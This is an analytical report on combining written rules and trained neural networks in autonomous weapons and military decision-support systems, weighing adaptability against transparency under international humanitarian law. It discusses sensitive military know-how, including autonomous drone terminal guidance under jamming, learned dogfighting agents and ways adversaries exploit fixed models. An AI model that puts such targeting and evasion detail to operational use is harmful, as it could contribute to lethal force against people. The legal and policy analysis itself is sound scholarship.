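# Combining rules and machine learning in autonomous military decisions: adaptability and transparency

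## The two kinds of reasoning and the dilemma between them

An autonomous decision system is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and produces a classification, recommendation or action without a person directing each step. Armed forces want such systems to find targets, steer drones, plan attacks and estimate the damage an attack would do. Engineers can either write rules for the machine to follow or train a model, usually a neural network, on many examples. Written rules work badly in situations the engineers did not foresee. Trained networks often work better in those situations, but they produce their outputs through millions of small calculations that no person can follow. This is a problem when the output is a decision to attack, because someone has to answer for it. A hybrid system uses both methods within a single decision and aims to combine the flexibility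 of the network with the transparency of the rules.

### Weapons and advisers

Some of these systems apply force and others only advise. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system gives information to a person who then decides what to do. It might flag vehicles in surveillance footage, forecast enemy troop movements or propose a list of targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) trace how an error leads to harm in each case. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a support system makes the same error, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This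 human check can be weaker than it appears, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (automation bias).

Changing a setting can move a system from one to the other of the two. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires without the operator. Partly for such reasons, states have struggled to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, cites a 2022 review that found twelve definitions from states and other major actors.

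The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and Sari (2026) quotes a version from the group's chair that specifies intervention "by a human operating the system". In September 2026 the chair said on the record that a system's capability determines whether it fits the description, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. On that reading, a missile battery with an auto-fire mode would seem to count even when its crew fires by hand. The group then adopted its final report by consensus,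 according to another United Nations transcript. In November the treaty's review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

These definitions rightly leave out artificial intelligence, because how much a machine does alone is separate from how it reasons. Schraagen points out that the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, two automatic gun systems that defend ships at short range, run on conventional logic-based programming. A fully autonomous weapon may therefore contain no neural network, and a tool that only advises people may consist almost entirely of one.

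### One task, done two ways

In their 2022 position paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers expected machines to be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones in the near future. The two ways of doing this are easiest to compare in a toy example with made-up numbers. Suppose a radar post has to label every aircraft it picks up.

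The first method is a written rule. Label the aircraft civilian if all three of these conditions hold, and military otherwise:

- its transponder, the radio device that answers radar with an identity code, replies with a civil code;
- it flies within 10 km of a published air route;
- its speed is below 1,000 km/h.

This component is rule-based, meaning that its behaviour follows from rules or formulas that people wrote and can read. The literature also calls such components "knowledge-driven" or "symbolic". People can find some of its faults just by reading it. For instance, it labels nearly every crop duster as military because crop dusters do not follow air routes.

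For the second method, engineers collect perhaps 50,000 radar tracks, each a series of measurements of position, height and speed together with any transponder reply, and people label each track military or civilian. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a track into a single number *p* between 0 and 1, which the engineers treat as the probability that the aircraft is military. The weights start out random. To train the network, the engineers run tracks through the formula, compare *p* with the correct label (1 for military, 0 for civilian), and shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this until the errors on a separate set of tracks stop falling. No one writes down what distinguishes a bomber from an airliner. The trained network is called a learned, or data-driven, component because its behaviour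 comes from training on data.

Now an airliner loses electrical power over the sea. Its transponder stops transmitting, and the pilot leaves the air route to reach the nearest runway. The aircraft is soon 40 km off course, flying at 600 km/h. Nobody at the radar post planned for this. The rule classifies the aircraft as "military" because two of the three conditions fail, and it will do so every time this happens until someone rewrites it.

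The network's output is harder to predict. If training made *p* depend mostly on how heavy jets climb and turn, *p* may stay low, and the label will then be right. If the 50,000 tracks included almost no civilian aircraft with a silent transponder, training may have given silence so much weight that *p* comes out at 0.97. Reading the weights will not reveal which is the case. Running the network on a few crippled airliners would, but the testers would have to think of that case first.

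Schraagen recounts that the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, performed well only within the narrow scope their designers had set. In one study of fault diagnosis, technicians had to interpret vague instructions from such a system, work out its goal and get it back on track after errors. Neural networks later did far better at recognising images and speech, without anyone having to write the knowledge down. Yet small alterations to an image can still make a network misidentify it, and a model trained on past data can become inaccurate as the world changes. Networks are thus more adaptable than rules, in that they perform better in situations their designers did not list in advance, but their adaptability is limited.

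The two methods differ most when someone investigates a decision afterwards. Suppose an investigator wants to know why the radar post labelled the airliner military. The rule's log shows that the aircraft sent no transponder reply, was 40 km from the route and was flying at 600 km/h. Anyone can see which conditions failed and argue about how to fix them. The network's log contains the track, the weights and the output of 0.97. The investigator can rerun the calculation and get 0.97 again, but that doesn't explain why the network produced that output.

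A hybrid system splits the decision between a network and written rules. The network could supply *p* as an intermediate variable, a value that a learned component passes to the rules. A rule could then forbid an attack unless *p* exceeds 0.95 and every scheduled flight in the area is accounted for on radar. The crippled airliner meets the first condition, but the rule still blocks the attack because a scheduled flight is no longer accounted for. It does so only because someone thought of missing flights when writing the rule. A hybrid system still requires foresight, but it lets designers write what they foresee into the rules.

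### Transparency, explanation, predictability, traceability

People often use these four words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion in the debate. Transparency is the degree to which a person can inspect how a system reaches its outputs. Schraagen calls a model transparent only if people can understand it as it stands, with no further explanation. The aircraft rule meets this standard, but the network does not.

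An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Engineers can produce one for an opaque network, for example by changing the inputs one at a time and measuring how *p* changes. The explanation then comes from a second calculation, which analyses the one the network made. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, but an unfaithful explanation can sound just as convincing.

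Predictability is the degree to which a user can foresee, before using a system, what it will do in given conditions. Traceability depends on developers and users keeping records of the data, processes and decisions that went into a system, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A network that nobody can read may still be fairly predictable if testers have run it on thousands of flights over the same stretch of sea and it labelled nearly all of them correctly. People can inspect a rulebook with four thousand interacting rules line by line, but it may still surprise those who wrote it. The log at the radar post made the network's 0.97 traceable but did not explain it. Blanchard and Bruun define reliability as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment, so the rule that mislabels crop dusters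 is transparent and predictable but not reliable.

Diplomats have begun to distinguish these terms too. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supports a draft of the expert group's report that lists predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as requirements. The draft also prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The list of requirements does not include transparency in the strict sense, so it leaves some room for systems that nobody can read but that testers can predict and engineers can explain.

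### Where the decisions fall

An attack is the end of a long sequence of decisions, and a machine may take over one of them or many. Kwik and colleagues summarise the targeting cycle of the United States and NATO in six steps:

1. Goal analysis: the commander studies the goals that higher levels have set and how best to reach them.
2. Target analysis: the staff identify eligible targets and estimate what attacking each would contribute and whether it would put civilians at risk.
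3. Capability analysis: the staff compare the available weapons and methods, looking for the mix that achieves the effect with the least collateral damage.
4. Capability assignment: the commander matches the chosen means to the targets, adds any further safeguards and passes the order down.
5. Execution: a lower-level commander runs through a small version of the whole cycle and carries out the attack, up to and past the moment when nobody can recall the weapon.
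6. Assessment: the staff record what the attack did to the target and to civilians, and the results feed into the next round of goal analysis.

Autonomous weapons operate during the execution stage. Decision-support systems can help at almost any stage, although Blanchard and Bruun consider their use for setting high-level goals more an aspiration than a reality.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of parties to an armed conflict, applies throughout, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are duties of care to verify the target, to choose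 means and targets that spare civilians, and to call off the attack when the facts change.

At the radar post, distinction means determining whether the aircraft is military. If it is a military transport over a town, proportionality requires weighing the harm falling wreckage could do to people below against the value of shooting the aircraft down. Precautions might mean waiting until it is over open water, and calling off the attack if the transponder resumes transmitting with a civil code.

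Whether machines can apply these rules is disputed, and most of the criticism concerns distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics misunderstand the rule, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy them. Deployment does matter. Kwik and colleagues give the example of a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects but is not necessarily indiscriminate, because it operates only underwater. This defence applies to weapons used where there are few civilians, but it offers little support for using them in a city.

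### The dilemma

Kwik and colleagues describe a "dual problem". The modern battlefield is so complex and changes so fast that armed forces in practice have to use data-driven techniques such as deep neural networks. But IHL requires decisions to be transparent enough for people to predict what a weapon will do and hold someone to account for what it did, and these techniques are the least transparent.

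How serious the dilemma is depends on the weapon's task. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship faces few unexpected situations, and written rules have worked well enough for it. The dilemma becomes a problem for weapons used in open, changing surroundings, and especially for weapons that target individual people. Blanchard and Bruun write that most of the international concern about machine learning is also about weapons that target people.

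Kwik and colleagues propose dividing the work between learned and rule-based components. The learned components, which they call the cognitive part, would identify the available courses of action, predict the results and estimate the military advantage and civilian harm of each. The rule-based components, the reasoning part, would then apply explicit legal tests to those estimates and reject any option that failed one.

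The authors justify allowing opaque methods in the cognitive part on legal grounds. IHL sets no rigid standard for how a commander estimates advantage or harm, and lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective, so the authors infer that the methods behind them can be less transparent than the tests themselves. This inference is open to challenge because a court can ask a commander to explain even a subjective estimate, and it cannot get such an explanation from a set of weights. The authors claim only "some degree" of transparency for their design, a hypothetical framework they have not built, and concede that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very hard to implement. At the radar post, the investigator could read the rule that *p* must exceed 0.95 but would still not know how the system arrived at 0.97.

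## Why changing battlefields favour learned components

The aircraft rule at the radar post used a transponder code, a distance and a speed. Other equipment had already extracted these from radio signals, so an engineer could write conditions about them. A drone's camera produces raw images, and rules are hard to write for raw sensor data. They are also hard to write when there are very many possible situations, when the enemy reacts, and when the radio link to a human operator is lost.

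### Where written rules run out

A computer receives a small black-and-white image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, as 307,200 brightness values, so a written rule for finding tanks has to be a rule about those values. An engineer can say that a tank has tracks and a turret, but then needs another rule for what a track looks like in brightness values, and attempts to write one usually fail. If the tank moves slightly to the left or a cloud covers the sun, nearly all the values change although the tank is the same. Training a model on labelled pictures avoids this problem because people can label the pictures without knowing how they recognise a tank.

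Even when the inputs are clean facts, there may be too many combinations for experts to consider one by one. Twenty yes/no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the transponder is replying and whether friendly aircraft are nearby, can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. An expert who spent one minute on each combination would need almost nine years of full-time work, and a 21st condition would double that. In practice one rule can cover many combinations. For example, a rule that applies whenever three particular conditions hold covers 131,072 of them. Such rules make the job feasible, but experts never look at most of the cases their rules cover.

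In a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes a case from the 2003 Iraq war involving the Patriot missile system, which runs on IF-THEN code. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Later, an officer ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would have this effect.

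Training examples also leave most combinations uncovered. The 50,000 training tracks at the radar post could cover fewer than 5% of a million combinations. For the rest, the network relies on a formula fitted to those examples. The formula often works well on new cases, which makes the network adaptable, but nobody has checked those cases either.

Rules are also weak against an opponent who can work them out. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes computer pilots that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote for simulated dogfights. One of them switches between a few scripted tactics. If an opponent closes in from behind, for example, it can slow down sharply so that the opponent overshoots. The script will brake again the next time, so an opponent who has seen this twice can hang back, wait for the aircraft to slow and then attack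 it.

Real opponents also change the conditions that defenders planned for. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone uses speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine relies on heavily, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving As Ukraine Scrambles To Blunt* (Altman, 2026). A rule written for slower, lower-flying drones would now be out of date, and a network trained only on such drones might be too.

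Learning does not fully protect a system against clever enemies, though people sometimes talk as if it does. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a conceptual review of military decision-making, notes that statistical learning assumes future data will resemble the training data, and that intelligent adversaries break this assumption on purpose. ARI adds that if a system always turns the same input into the same output, a capable enemy can study it and look for inputs that mislead it. A network with fixed weights usually behaves this way, so an enemy can still learn a lot by watching it, even though it is harder to read than a script.

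### Jamming and the missing operator

When a machine encounters a situation that its rules do not cover, it can stop and refer the decision to a person. That is often the best option, but it requires a working communications link. If jamming cuts the link, a drone can abandon its mission, continue blindly on its last course or rely on its own camera.

In Ukraine, camera-based guidance has become a common response to jamming. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, operators still flew the drones manually, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes the usual sequence. A person chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the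 software then keeps correcting the course to follow the target, even if the video or command link fails.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, called this "target lock" very useful. Jamming is one reason, and steep dives are another. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through an onboard satellite terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive just before impact. Some drones can also fly a route without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps.

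In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that trucks had secretly carried close to their targets. Ukraine says drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. It also says the operation hit 41 aircraft.

Most of this evidence is testimony from users and officials. It shows that soldiers value the function, but a comparison of hit rates with and without it would be far more informative. UNIAN notes that the guidance can range from a pre-programmed process to a more advanced system with AI, so some of these drones may use little machine learning.

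The learned component also has a narrow job. Usually a person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to track it during the final approach. Longer autonomous flights are riskier. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warns that an error during a 200 km autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

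### Learned pilots

Air combat has produced the best-known contest between a learned system and a person. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, chose eight teams to build computer pilots for simulated close-range fights between F-16s. APL ran the contest and built the practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level at a fixed speed. DeMay and colleagues liken another, which was scripted to brake when followed, to a novice pilot, and the most advanced, which was trained by reinforcement learning, to an expert.

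In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards or penalties, without labelled examples. Training adjusts the program's weights so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. APL's program fought stored copies of its own earlier versions, and faced the more skilled copies more often. Each time it won often enough, the software stored a new copy and made the task a little more like the full dogfight.

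In the August 2020 finals of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and then Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. Its agent went on to win all five fights against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The teams had spent less than a year on development, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

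The winning agent flew straight at its opponent and fired very accurately as the two closed. According to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing teams, fighter pilots do not typically use this attack. The agent learned it on its own, and programmers writing rules from what good pilots do would probably have left it out.

Still, the trials are weaker evidence about changing battlefields than the score suggests. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in a real theatre of war. It therefore did not have to recognise anything through a sensor, the task at which rules are weakest. The rules of the simulation also stayed fixed, which DeMay and colleagues give as one reason reinforcement learning suited it so well. GTRI adds that fighter pilots do not typically train in virtual reality, which Banger had to use.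 Five fights are also a small sample. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each one would still lose all five about one time in 20.

Developers have since moved learned agents into real aircraft and to longer ranges. Combat beyond visual range is hard to learn, according to Sun and Tan's (2026) paper on the simulator *BVR Sim*, because agents have incomplete information and limited weapons, and must make long chains of decisions while managing the aircraft's energy.

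In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that by the third flight Centaur was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D and cueing the pilot aboard the Gripen E to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs they cut off the data from the command aircraft to see how Centaur performed without it. Cutting off the data is directly relevant to adaptability, but the companies announced no score. In November 2026 Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported Saab's announcement that it had now flown its own agents, trained on millions of simulated flight hours, again without a score.

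American tests have mostly shown that an agent can control the aircraft. DARPA (2026) reports that an agent has flown a converted standard F-16 with a pilot on board who can take over by flipping a switch. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts by the experimental X-62A using live sensor data. DARPA's programme manager said many hard questions remain about how such agents would perform in the confusion of war.

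Simulation studies provide more numbers, but under narrower conditions. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) compares a learned drone agent with two non-learning methods. One searches for good routes by repeatedly improving candidate solutions, and the other calculates the best strategy against a rational opponent. Across 50 runs per method, the learned agent had the highest median reward and the most consistent results. However, it was trained to maximise reward, so this measure favours it, and neither of the other methods was a hand-written set of rules.

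Conditions vary little in other experiments too. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), two aircraft fight two others inside a box of 200 by 100 km. All four start at the same height and speed with four missiles each, and flying into the boundary counts as being shot down. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver* (2026) keeps the opponents fixed during both training and evaluation. An agent that does well there has learned to beat those opponents. These experiments do not test whether it could beat an opponent who changes tactics after the first loss, which is what matters in a war.

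### When conditions differ from the training data

Learned components can also fail badly when conditions change. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that then has to interpret images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks quite different.

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected 50,000 pictures of household items, which they had people photograph at home from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Image-recognition networks performed 40 to 45% worse on these pictures than on the standard tests. Networks since trained on far larger and more varied collections do much better on the same pictures, which suggests that variety in the training data matters a great deal. But armed forces have fewer pictures of enemy vehicles in conditions such as snow than the internet has of everyday objects.

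Accuracy can also fall because a rare case becomes common. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that the radar post's network correctly labels 98% of ordinary tracks but only 40% of those from civilian aircraft with silent transponders. If such aircraft make up 1% of all tracks, overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 97.4%. If jamming then silences many more transponders and the share rises to 20%, accuracy drops to 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 86.4%, even though the network is unchanged.

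The output doesn't reveal the drop, since a score of 0.97 for a crippled airliner looks the same as a 0.97 for a bomber. ARI warns that a targeting model used outside the setting it was trained for will give confident wrong answers, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably catch them in time. Engineers can add a check that compares new inputs with the training data, but they then have to decide how much difference to allow. Written rules have an advantage here because a rulebook can end with an instruction to refer every remaining case to a person. The aircraft rule had no such instruction, but adding one would be easy.

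### Adapting and updating

Project Maven, an American military programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage and other imagery, ran into this problem in Ukraine. Ogîgău-Neamțiu puts its accuracy above 90% in good conditions. But according to ARI, which relies on a podcast interview, the training data for its image recognition initially represented only the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements after Russia's invasion, it was of little use. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

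When Maven's model was failing in Ukraine, people noticed and changed it, so it would be misleading to say that Maven adapted. Adaptability is what a model can do with the weights it already has. A model that engineers freeze at deployment may handle a new situation well because its training data contained something similar, but it will repeat the same mistake until someone retrains it. Updating means changing the weights, usually by further training on new data, and it can correct failures that the old model could not overcome.

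A learned component can be updated quickly, at least in a simulator. For Centaur's third flight, Helsing's head of AI estimated that the agent had gathered the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience in a few hours. He called the ability to update the model one of the project's key successes.

But after an update, earlier test results may no longer hold. Suppose the engineers at the radar post retrain the network on 500 airliners with silent transponders, and it now labels them correctly. The retraining has made silence count for less, so a bomber that flies with its transponder off, which the old network caught, may now get a low *p*. Every output depends on many of the same weights, so the engineers have to rerun the old tests as well as test the airliners, and the change may also require a new legal review. Editing a written rule can have side effects too, but an engineer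 can usually trace which cases the edit affects.

If a model keeps learning during a mission, the version in use will not be quite the one that testers approved. Freezing the model solves that problem but lets the enemy study a system that doesn't change. If retesting takes longer than the enemy needs to change tactics, a commander has to choose between an outdated model and an untested one.

### Which functions need learning

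Recognising objects in images or other raw signals needs learning because nobody can write adequate rules for it. The same is largely true of following a chosen target through smoke and changing light after the link has failed. The need for learning is less clear in manoeuvring against a skilled opponent. Scripts can do this at a basic level, but the dogfight results suggest that learning finds good tactics that experts would not have written down.

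Many other functions gain little from learned components. Ogîgău-Neamțiu gives ballistics and route planning on known terrain as cases where the inputs determine the right answer. Physics determines where a shell will land, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest path through a road network. A neural network could imitate either calculation, but it would add errors and make the result harder to check.

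A single task can also be divided this way. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the learned part chooses a heading, an altitude, a speed and when to release a weapon. A separate controller for each type of aircraft then does the flying. To use a different aircraft, engineers can change the controller and keep the same set of choices for the learned part.

Predicting an enemy's next move is the most difficult case. Written rules handle it poorly, and learned models depend on patterns that the enemy has every reason to break, so such a forecast deserves less trust than a label that a model assigns to a photograph.

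People decide the limits on the use of force, such as that a hospital is off limits or that nobody may fire without authorisation, and no amount of data would reveal those decisions. A changing battlefield can make it harder to tell whether a building is a hospital, so identifying hospitals is a job for a learned component, while the ban on attacking them can stay a written rule.

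## What the laws of war require a decision to show

The ban on attacking hospitals comes from the Geneva Conventions and from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them. The Protocol also sets out distinction, proportionality and precautions in detail. Its articles oblige states and commanders to find out certain things before using force and to act when something goes wrong, though none deals with neural networks. An opaque system can make these duties difficult to meet. The difficulty depends on whether a duty requires predictability, an explanation of one decision, or a record that investigators can use later.

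| When | Articles | Duty | What it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a state adopts a weapon | 36 | Determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Predictability in each kind of circumstance |
| Before an attack | 48, 51, 57 | Verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Predictability at this place and time, and evidence about the target |
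| During an attack | 57 | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive | Fresh information and a way to stop |
| After an attack | 85–87 | Keep violations from recurring and prosecute the gravest | A record, and often an explanation |

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Kwik and Van Engers, who went on to help write the hybrid proposal described earlier, note in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) that much of this law still binds states outside the treaty as custom. Lawyers disagree about whether those states must hold a formal weapon review, but an unlawful weapon is unlawful whether or not it is reviewed. The paper deals mainly with physical weapons and leaves out software that only advises.

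### Before a state adopts a weapon

A weapon fails the Article 36 review if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher that the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at particular targets in Zagreb. That judgment depended on the rockets' accuracy and required no explanation of why a particular rocket landed where it did.

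Reviewers can judge a network by its error rate in much the same way, but an error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. An engineer can use ballistics to calculate how much more a rocket will scatter at a longer range, but no comparable theory predicts what a network will do with airliners unlike any in its training data. At the radar post, the network labelled 97.4% of all tracks correctly but only 40% of those from civilian aircraft with silent transponders. Because Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", reviewers need the second figure as much as the first. They could then approve the network on condition that nobody relies on it where jamming silences transponders, which would turn the test results into a plain instruction that a commander can follow.

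At this stage, an explanation mainly helps reviewers decide what to test. If engineers discover that *p* depends mostly on the transponder, they know to collect tracks of aircraft whose transponders are silent. Without the explanation, they may never test that case. Testers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so Kwik and Van Engers recommend that developers either build models people can interpret or add explanations before the weapon enters service.

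The laws of war give no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. They do not demand perfection, because no weapon has ever been accurate every time, and one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But some writers cited in the article hold that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote chance that it will behave unforeseeably. Taken literally, this test would probably rule out most machine-learned components in open, changing environments. The article urges states to consider what numerical standard they would accept for opaque systems.

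### Before and during an attack

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to compare the civilian harm it "may be expected to cause" with the military advantage "anticipated". Both phrases concern what someone could foresee before the attack. A commander who uses the available information and judges reasonably in good faith does not break the rule if the attack then goes wrong through bad luck. But this protection assumes that the commander had some basis for an expectation.

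A commander using a conventional bomb bases the decision on factors such as wind, visibility and distance. For a learned system, Kwik and Van Engers add the number of other people and machines nearby, whether these are helping, opposing or ignoring the system, and what countermeasures the enemy might try. The commander would need to know how a slight change in any of these factors could alter the weapon's behaviour.

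This does not require an explanation of the network's calculations. The authors consider it unrealistic to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, and think it would probably be enough for commanders to understand how the inputs affect the weapon's behaviour. Developers have to find the weapon's weaknesses beforehand and tell commanders about them. The Patriot system's designers did not focus enough on finding weaknesses, so this did not happen before its friendly-fire incidents in Iraq.

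Verifying a target depends more on evidence than on predictability. If the radar post reports 0.97, the commander can check flight schedules or try to reach the pilot by radio. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A system that labels people would therefore have to indicate reliably when a label is in doubt, which the radar post's network failed to do with the crippled airliner.

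The duty to cancel an attack requires somebody to learn that the facts have changed while they can still act. Once a drone has lost its link, no explanation it produces will reach the commander in time. The commander can limit the area and duration of the mission beforehand, or designers can program the drone to abort when it detects certain changes. If an operator is still watching, an explanation could help. An operator who learned that the silent transponder accounted for most of the 0.97, and who knew that someone was jamming transponders, would have a good reason to hold fire.

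### After an attack

States must suppress violations of the Protocol, which includes investigating them, disciplining people and changing instructions. They must also put those responsible for grave breaches on trial. Investigators first need a record of the sensor data, the version of the model weights in use, the output, the orders and any warnings the commander had received. Some weapons destroy themselves when they hit the target, so the record must be saved elsewhere before impact.

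Investigators also need to know what caused an error so that they can prevent it from happening again, and this is where the law comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single decision. If they find that an enemy trick caused the error, engineers can try to remove the weakness from every system that runs the same software, and other commanders can allow for it in the meantime. Rerunning the network on the saved track gives investigators little idea of which other tracks it would get wrong.

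Punishment depends largely on what people knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This is a high threshold, and a user who could not have foreseen the result does not meet it. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could in effect shield users and designers from punishment by keeping them ignorant. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that responsibility for errors and violations would become harder to establish without specific rules on autonomous weapons.

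Test reports and written warnings would show what the commander knew on the day, whereas an explanation that engineers produce months later would not. For example, in the American financial trading case *US v. Coscia*, the court found that a trader had intended to manipulate the market with an algorithm that placed false orders. It relied heavily on testimony that he had asked programmers for that function. If he had told a learning system only to maximise profit, and the system had learned to place false orders during training, his intent would have been much harder to prove.

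Explanations matter more for causation. Suppose a gust of wind carries a missile into an apartment building next to a military radio station. Most legal systems still treat the person who launched it as the cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque system, nobody may know whether the user's settings, the surroundings or an enemy's action led to the error, so courts may hesitate to blame the user.

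### How far the case against opaque models goes

Kwik and Van Engers argue from these duties that IHL, though it does not regulate opaque models directly, depends throughout on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and find out afterwards why it failed. A fully opaque weapon frustrates so many of these duties that, they write, "an argument could be made" that a state may be unable to use it lawfully.

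The word "fully" limits the article's conclusion to systems that offer no degree of interpretability. The article distinguishes weak black boxes, whose variables analysts can roughly rank by importance, from strong ones, which do not allow even that. The radar post's engineers can vary the inputs and measure how *p* changes, so the conclusion probably would not cover their network. The argument therefore rules out fewer weapons than it first seems to, and a developer could avoid it with quite modest analysis.

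It also applies to whole systems. A system can be opaque even when people can interpret each model in it, because the models may interact in ways nobody can follow. Adding readable rules to a network therefore does not by itself make the combination readable.

The article acknowledges that making a system interpretable means giving up some performance. Designers sometimes add randomness so that enemies cannot learn a system's patterns, and removing it makes the system more predictable to the enemy as well as to its own side. How much performance a state should give up for interpretability is a separate legal question, which the article leaves open.

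### The case for tested reliability

The Protocol's text supports the opposing view, since no article requires a weapon or a decision to be explainable. Human commanders also cannot list everything that went into their decisions. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that soldiers often judge by intuition whether a civilian running towards them is a threat, or whether an attack would kill too many people. They compare this to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. If the law accepts such judgements from people, it seems odd to demand a full account from a machine.

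An officer's account of a decision may also be unfaithful, because people invent reasons afterwards without noticing. But a court can question the officer about what he saw and ask other officers what they would have expected in his place. A network may make errors that no officer would make, which leaves the court with little to compare them to. The law has relied on other people being able to assess a decision, and has never required complete insight into how someone made it. Assessing a machine's decision requires at least good records and test results.

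*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that people overrate explanations in war. Its claims differ by type of weapon. For those without AI, such as a missile that homes in on radar signals, predictability may be enough, because users only need to know when the weapon will work and when it will not.

He writes that explanations for opaque weapons that operate without human oversight "hold zero value during deployments", because nobody is there to read them. Reading them beforehand would not help much either, because the weapon may meet a target from any angle and in any weather. A list of every possible explanation would be too long to use, and a shortened list might leave out the situation that occurs.

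If a person supervises the weapon, the claim is weaker. Explanations might help, but they might also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network analyses a picture of a dog. One heat map marks the evidence in the image for a Siberian husky, and another marks the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look nearly the same. An operator who saw only one of them could easily accept it as a good reason for the network's answer. A fuller explanation would take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also fears that officers will move between systems without enough training because each one comes with explanations, or that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality.

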